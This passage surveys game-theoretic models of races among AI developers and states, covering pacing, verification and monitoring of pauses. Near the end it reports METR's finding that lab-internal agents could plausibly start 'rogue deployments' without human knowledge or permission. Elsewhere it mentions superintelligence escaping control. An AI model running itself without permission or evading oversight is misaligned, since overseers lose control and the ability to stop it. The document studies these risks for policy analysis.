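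This can happen even when the prize isn't winner-take-all. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

The number of labs also has a large effect in Gan's model. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Each lab keeps its own computing power when others join, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total. Gan also assumes at first that extra labs add danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

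These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the strength of the contest to make that the equilibrium. At such a high risk, impatience and the externality can't explain so much haste, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If labs are hurrying because they think the danger is small, or because they doubt that delay would help, this method would wrongly attribute that haste to the contest.

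The result depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second, an average of 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, but in this model a lab whose leaders believed such a figure could race even with no prize at stake.

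### One careful lab, or no secrets

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's research share by itself, the others slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of the danger comes from the two labs that are still racing. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, since each could gain by speeding up again.

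Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about being the first to slow down. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three equal labs slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep no matter who won. With five labs, the threshold is fifteen times. Below these thresholds, the others speed up. In Gan's main example the ratio is exactly three, so rivals respond only to a large slowdown.

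If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This would end the contest and also remove the externality, because a lab that sped up would advance every lab and make all their systems more dangerous, so it would face the full danger of its own research. Even if every lab published everything, foreign rivals could also read the findings, and Gan's model omits their response.

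### A catastrophe that cancels out

The most pessimistic result in this literature is that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. It comes from David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025.

Suppose AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. It costs *I* to deploy, is safe with probability *p*, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

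Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Both payoffs include the disaster term, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player would rather lead than follow whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *pV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

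If *p* is 0.6, *I* is 6 and *D* is 300, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 10, but deploying leaves them better off only if it is worth more than 210. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 410 and leaves the first unchanged. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region without making players more reluctant to deploy.

The disaster term cancels in the AGI race only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally unsafe system, so waiting does not change the danger. In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, a state that holds back from a first strike preserves the peace, so its payoff from waiting is about 0 instead of −(1 − *p*)*D*. With the same figures, it would strike only if success were worth more than 210, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

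The cancellation fails if both players can wait and waiting makes AGI safer. In Tan's model safety does improve with time, but the comparison that produces the suicide region leaves out the option of waiting together. Suppose AGI is worth 100, and two players who both wait can raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.9. Ignore the cost of delay, and let a coin toss decide who leads whenever both make the same choice. One player's average payoffs are then:

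| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 12 | −120 |
| **Player deploys now** | −66 | −93 |

Deploying is still better if the rival is certain to deploy, as Tan concludes, but waiting is better by 78 if the rival waits. The player should therefore wait if it sees at least a 26% chance that its rival will wait. Doubling the harm from a disaster lowers that threshold to 14%, so a worse disaster now favours restraint.

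Other models reach the same conclusion when they let players hold back together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where safety can catch up during a pause, a high enough shared hazard rules out racing. Tan also describes a model from RAND, an American research organisation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes players who have not yet begun to race, whereas in a race already under way each should assume that the other will keep accelerating. Knowing whether a particular rival would do so requires evidence from outside the models.

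The disaster also stops cancelling out when developers think their AGIs differ in safety, but then it can make the race worse. Suppose a developer believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. With *D* at 300, deploying first is worth an extra 300 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 30 to it, because this keeps the rival from deploying. That is more than the deployment cost of 6, so the developer would rush to deploy even an AGI that earned it nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and concludes that a limited AI disaster could speed up the race by making each side more afraid of the other's system. If both developers believe their own AGI is safer, at least one of them is wrong. A developer that thought its rival's AGI was safer would have the opposite incentive and might let the rival deploy first.

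Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any catastrophe, because afterwards there may be nobody left to collect it. The collateral would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster to make the leader as cautious as the two players would jointly want. Tan admits this is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. A smaller sum would still help. The second remedy is for the winner to share the prize. With *p* at 0.6, *I* at 6 and *D* at 300, the follower would need about 49% of it, so winning would bring almost no advantage.

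## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Ana does better by skipping her hose check whatever Ben does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, if both players can wait, each does better by copying its rival, which game theorists call a *stag hunt*. Preventing a race is much easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, so the case for or against an AI agreement often depends on which game its author thinks developers are playing.

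### The order of the payoffs

Suppose two players can each hold back or race. Four payoffs describe the game from one player's side:

- *R*, the reward, if both hold back
- *T*, the temptation, if the player races and the rival holds back
- *P*, the punishment, if both race
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, if the player holds back and the rival races

Their order determines the game:

| Game | Order | Best choice | Stable outcomes |
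|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Race, whatever the rival does | Both race |
| Stag hunt | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | Do the same as the rival | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | Do the opposite of the rival | One races and the other holds back |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

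In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement even if it is certain that the other will keep it. A treaty therefore has to change the payoffs, for example through fines or sanctions. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so a treaty only has to convince each that the other will comply. In chicken, if both sides promise to hold back, each is tempted to cheat, and the stable outcomes leave one side ahead. Negotiators must either settle which side gives way and what it gets in return, or penalise racing as in a prisoner's dilemma.

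General descriptions of AI competition seldom make clear which game it is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which provides test scenarios for language models, matches races for new capabilities to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. An AI race can involve all three. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats safety among AI companies as a collective action problem, in which competition pushes companies to take more risk than many of them would like. That description fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which cooperation has failed.

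### One game with two sets of numbers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple game about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Two sides each choose to pause or build. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. If one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *p*, in which case both sides get *D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. The payoffs are therefore:

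*R* = 0

*T* = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*

*P* = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*

*S* = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

Let *W* be 1, *L* be −1 and *D* be −9, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. One side's average payoffs at two levels of risk are:

| | *p* = 5%, rival pauses | *p* = 5%, rival builds | *p* = 20%, rival pauses | *p* = 20%, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −1.40 | 0 | −2.60 |
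| **Build** | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds, but a side would lose 1.00 by building if the rival pauses, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

The change happens where building alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause:

(1 − *p*)*W* = *p*|*D*|, and so *p* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

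With these figures, the crossover is at 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would be at 1%.

The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and the loser would have no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only when a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It also doesn't depend on retaliation, because each side is deterred from building by the danger from its own AI.

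*L* does not appear in the crossover formula, because a side that builds alone cannot lose the race. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other.

Suppose a side thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*. At a 20% risk, pausing is worth −2.6(1 − *q*) on average, and building is worth −1.0*q* − 1.8(1 − *q*). Pausing is better if *q* is more than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. With the same *W*, *L* and *D*, the threshold for *q* at any risk *p* above the crossover is (1 − *p*)/(9*p*), which is 81% at a 12% risk and 11% at a 50% risk. A stag hunt just past the crossover is therefore not much easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

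AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace had made much the same argument in 2022, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In one of Grace's games, building costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival if the AI is safe, and any building carries a 50% chance that both sides lose 10. On average, building alone is worth −1, building together −6 and pausing while the rival builds −10. This is a stag hunt, but pausing alone is so much worse than building together that, even with a 50% risk of disaster, a player would need to be 80% sure its rival would pause before doing so itself.

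### When two racers are more dangerous than one

The games so far assume that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. In 2023, Grace wrote in Time that the game could also depend on how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if one side races and 20% if both do, perhaps because a lone racer has time to test its system. Suppose also that losing to a safe AI is only mildly bad, with *L* at −0.2. The payoffs become:

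| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −0.64 |
| **Race** | 0.50 | −1.48 |

This game is chicken because each side wants to race if the other will hold back, and to hold back if the other will race. A mild *L* helps but isn't essential, since with these risks the game remains chicken until *L* falls to about −1.7. Below that, giving way is bad enough that both sides race, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

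In chicken, unlike in the stag hunt, trusting a rival to hold back is a reason to race. A side here should race if it is more than 63% sure that its rival will hold back, so a reputation for caution encourages the rival to race. A side that can make its own racing look unstoppable may persuade the other to give way, but if both try this, they both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

A second racer can also add so much danger that each side would pause without an agreement. Suppose each side's AI has its own 20% chance of causing a disaster, even if it comes second. If both build, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%. With *L* back at −1, building together is worth −3.24 and pausing alone is worth −2.60, so pausing is now better whatever the rival does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* grants, in a reply to a reader, that this can happen if the loser's AI is dangerous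 too. Under this assumption, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below a 10% risk per AI and a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%. Above that, each side is better off pausing even if its rival builds.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at baseline is first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

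With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, the average payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Accelerating against a rival at baseline adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 24 to a player's payoff, before subtracting the cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 24. Above 24, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt. Sharing the prize helps here too, because raising *B* from 20 to 70 would lower the threshold from 24 to 9.

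If the rival accelerates, *c* cancels out, as the disaster does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and a country gains 24 by accelerating too. It is therefore stable for both countries to accelerate, however large *c* is. Under these payoffs, a country should stay at baseline if it thinks its rival is at least 24/*c* likely to do the same. This threshold is 60% if *c* is 40 and 10% if *c* is 240.

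In this model, AGI still arrives and one country still wins when rivals stay at baseline, so staying there is not a pause. The RAND result is therefore about whether rivals can develop AGI more carefully. It doesn't show whether they could agree not to build it.

Abraham and colleagues also let countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so nine rounds pass without it on average, and each country keeps the same pace throughout. With *c* at 10, a country gains 14 from the final contest by accelerating alone. It will still choose baseline if doing so earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. That could happen if customers paid more for carefully tested products, but a hurried developer might just as easily earn more by selling new products sooner.

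Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model it could arise only if the slower country were more likely to be first and either second place were worth more than first or acceleration did good rather than harm. But in the model *c* has the same value whether one country accelerates or both do, which rules out the thin-ice case from the start. If *c* were 10 with one country accelerating and 40 with both, the game would be chicken, because holding back alone would be worth 26 and accelerating together would be worth 20. Abraham and colleagues list a risk that rises with a second racer as a possible extension of their work.

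Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes a realistic outcome only after Root adds existential and other large risks that build up over time.

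### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the stag hunt a *trust dilemma*. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then try to show that, under these assumptions, the race is self-defeating.

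A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would build superintelligence only if it expected the other to.

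This conclusion depends on how much a state gains by winning. Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. But a 5% chance of disaster is not negligible, and in the simple game above a state still benefits from building alone. Their argument is stronger for a state that wants only security. Such a state gains almost nothing by dominating a rival that isn't building, so *W* and the crossover are both close to 0. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake has a larger *W* and could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

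Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation the best choice in every case.) With the intended figures, a state should cooperate if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an agreement could work even if each side's means of checking compliance were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But a state may need to be much surer of its rival if it would lose its independence by holding back alone.

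### Unequal rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead. Each chooses to race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes all. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount that can be much larger than 1.

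They identify four "worlds". The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which luck plays a fairly small part (their σ is 0.1). The frontrunner in the last column has a lead of 0.2 and wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, equal rivals | Cost of catastrophe, clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
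| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Trust, the game is again a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner would still win 62% of the time if it paused and the laggard raced, so it can be careful and still probably win. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard adds to the danger only when it wins. More trust would not help, because the laggard races even though it knows the frontrunner will pause. An agreement would have to include a reward for the laggard if it pauses or a penalty if it races.

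Luck makes restraint easier, as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If σ rises to 0.2, equal rivals enter Trust at a cost of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but some state always wins in their model, so σ measures how far luck decides the winner. The result therefore doesn't show that doubts about superintelligence itself would encourage restraint.

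The 15% figure is a judgement loosely based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these measures how much risk a state would add by racing instead of pausing. If that added risk were 5%, Trust would start at a cost of 2.9 instead of 1.6 for equal rivals, according to the paper's formulas.

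Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, and the model supports that. They don't claim that the conditions for this hold today. Their plain-language account, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

### Whether both sides are worried

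The fact that developers are racing does not establish which game they are in, because both sides racing is stable in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) warns against treating people's behaviour as proof of their incentives. Grace imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse, because those cities don't know what the horses contain either.

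Each side's beliefs about the danger matter more, because one sceptical side is enough to start the race, however high its rival puts the risk. If one side in the simple game puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the sceptical side expects to gain from building whatever its rival does, so it builds. The worried side knows this and builds too, because it estimates its payoff at −1.80 if it builds and −2.60 if it doesn't.

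The worried side might be able to persuade the sceptic to pause by offering something in return, such as access to markets or chips. The worried side would gain 1.80 from a joint pause, whereas the sceptic would give up only 0.50 by not building alone, so a trade could leave both better off. But such a bargain rewards a side for appearing unconcerned, which gives a worried government a reason to hide its fears.

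Two sides that both fear the risk may still build if each underestimates the other's fear. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5% and will therefore build. Each can then be at most 40% confident that its rival will pause, which is below the 44% it needs to pause too, so both build. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. avoid this problem by assuming that both countries assess the danger in the same way, and both papers list differing beliefs as a subject for later work.

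Agreeing about *p* isn't enough either, because two sides can give a disaster the same odds but value winning differently. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that an individual decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If winning were then as good as a disaster is bad, the crossover would rise to 50%. The essay's author thought this might influence the heads of AI companies but probably not government officials.

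*p* should include more than the risk that an AI escapes control. *Against racing to AGI* points out that solving that problem would leave other catastrophic risks, including people deliberately misusing an AI that does exactly what they ask. A government that counts only loss of control may treat its situation as a prisoner's dilemma when a fuller estimate of *p* would make it a stag hunt.

### When losing looks as bad as a disaster

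A side that pauses is guaranteed defeat only if its rival keeps building. If both pause, neither loses. The common reply that no state will accept defeat to avoid a mere risk of catastrophe therefore applies only when one side pauses alone. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this reply, arguing that states will race even when the danger is high because they regard "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" as worse.

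In the simple game, this reply makes trust harder without moving the crossover. The confidence that a side needs before it will pause is:

| Chance of disaster | Losing is a ninth as bad as disaster (*L* = −1) | Losing is as bad as disaster (*L* = −9) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

A state that will cooperate only if it is at least 96% confident that its rival will too is formally in a stag hunt, but it will behave much as it would in a prisoner's dilemma unless it can monitor its rival very closely.

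In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. If the United States cares only about its survival, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This threshold is in tension with their view that far-from-perfect verification would be enough, although their argument also includes the dangers of war and domestic upheaval, which the example leaves out.

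People disagree about how bad losing would be. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace recounts conversations in which friends argue that even a small chance of surviving makes it vital for the better side to win. Grace doubts that a foreign winner's values would be much worse, since any people who controlled such an AI might create a similarly good future.

Grace also questions whether racing is the best response to a rival that is certain to race. In one of Grace's models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of the player's. A player that puts everything into safety gives up its entire 50% chance of being first, but this is still its best choice because it makes the likely winner's AI much safer. Grace thinks the model is probably not very good, but it shows that a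 player can have a selfish reason to slow down against a rival that is certain to race, which neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt allows.

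## Restraint over time and hidden progress

In a one-shot game, each player must choose without knowing what its rival will do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of moves would be more realistic, and Fudenberg and Koh model one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, a firm that slows down can speed up again if nobody follows. This makes restraint much easier, provided each firm can see what the other is doing.

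### Pacing a moving threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow with the distance from the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

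A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold keep pace with it as it rises at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

Slowing from full speed to *g* costs a firm some growth. If both slow, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. Comparing these costs with the hazard that a race would bring gives three regions. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5:

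| Hazard | Stable strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the lowest region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma between themselves, however bad the race is for everyone else. Where pacing is better for both, it is also stable, because a firm that sprints ahead gains little once its rival sees this and races too. Repeated choice with perfect monitoring therefore removes the prisoner's dilemma and leaves something like a stag hunt in the middle region.

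It can also mean that a firm risks little by testing whether its rival will cooperate. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races on, it gets 0.345, in units of its starting profit. If it slows until its rival draws level, it gets 0.370 if the rival then slows too, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and it has to race again. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if the firm thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will slow too. With a lead of 0.3, however, it would race on even if it were certain that the rival would cooperate, because it would give up too much by waiting.

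Pacing also fails in this model if capability is already far above the threshold. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and firms prefer to keep racing if safety would take a long time to catch up.

### Why faster safety progress may not be enough

When safety advances faster, pacing sacrifices less growth, and both cutoffs fall. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability crosses the threshold, faster safety progress can end the race. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, so racing is no longer stable.

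The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance from the threshold. Faster safety progress then makes racing less rewarding but also less dangerous, because the racers move away from the threshold more slowly. With the same α, β and discount rate, racing at *g* = 0.5 is stable, meaning that firms that expect each other to race will do so, as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. At *g* = 0.9 this limit is about 4.8, and it stays above 4 as *g* approaches 1.

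The threshold also rises in this model regardless of what firms do. A firm can wait for safety research but can't fund more of it, so the model doesn't cover a developer that slows down to move staff and computing power into safety.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model earns nothing and poses no danger, and the rival can't see it. A firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival reacts, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing afterwards.

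In the middle region, pacing is therefore stable only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above, the longest such lag is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Hidden progress undermines pacing most when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable at any lag, since a sprint is too dangerous even if it goes unpunished. But racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, because if a firm level with a racing rival slows down, the rival sets the frontier and the danger is no lower.

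Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is dated April 7, six weeks after the company began using the model internally.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is less realistic. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though they couldn't have made these very hard to shut down. OpenAI has described pausing access to a model after limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had missed. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, cheating is less attractive than in the mathematical model, because the cheat takes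 on the risk before earning anything. But a hidden model can also help build its successor, so a secret lead might grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. METR's exercise was a step in that direction, since the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about their pace of progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeated assessments of a whole company are more promising than checks on one model at its public release. But a company could quietly withdraw from the exercise before approving the use of its private information, and a company with something to hide would have the most reason to do so. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities, but a rival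 would need such comparisons to know whether the others were still pacing.

### How good monitoring has to be

In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, so a firm can't stop to test its rival's response and then resume racing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news takes long enough to arrive, racing until disaster becomes stable.

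The delay needed can be very long. In the paper's worked example, it has to average more than 15 units of time, even though the hazard is so high that racing firms should expect a disaster after one unit. Shorter delays still do harm, because each firm would like the other to stop first.

Faster news can also make things worse if each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. A firm can stop at an agreed moment or keep going until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. Faster news makes the second option more attractive, but if both firms choose it, neither stops. With an 8% chance that the rival is rational, rational firms in the example can stop simultaneously when the average delay in learning of a stop is longer than 2.3 units. When the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will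 follow quickly. The harmful effect appears only when each firm puts the chance of a rational rival between about 7% and 12%, so it is a weak argument against monitoring.

Monitoring between states must also leave enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as it catches up.

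Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1.0 for an open race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore miss two cheats in three and still deter a rational government. A government that can't tolerate a 68% chance of missing a cheat would want much better monitoring.

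Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which shortens the follower's catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have to find a breach sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the required monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

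These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. They also depend on counting being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though in Gan's own calibration a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still finish first after restarting. More generally, if computing power keeps growing, an agreement needs better monitoring as it ages.

### Developers that copy success

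In the models so far, firms work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. It simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers move at speed 1 and pay a small cost for their precautions. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything. In the main version, the setback doesn't hurt the rival.

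When the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, the payoffs per round are roughly as follows, with 1 standing for what each of two safe developers gets:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* < 1 − 1/*s*. The extra speed is then collectively worth the risk. Safe conduct spreads only if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 3*s*(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

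If unsafe developers are 50% faster (*s* = 1.5), the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe conduct spreads even though all the developers would be better off if they all acted safely. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and a stag hunt above that. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that takes the prize. The next section describes *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people play a similar race.

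Han and colleagues also include conditional developers, which start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy does not help in a short race, because a developer that starts safe falls behind an unsafe rival and loses the entire prize. It helps a great deal in a very long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize. With the paper's main parameter values and no outside detection, developers that are always safe outcompete unsafe ones only if the risk is above 64%, while conditional developers do so if it is above 25%.

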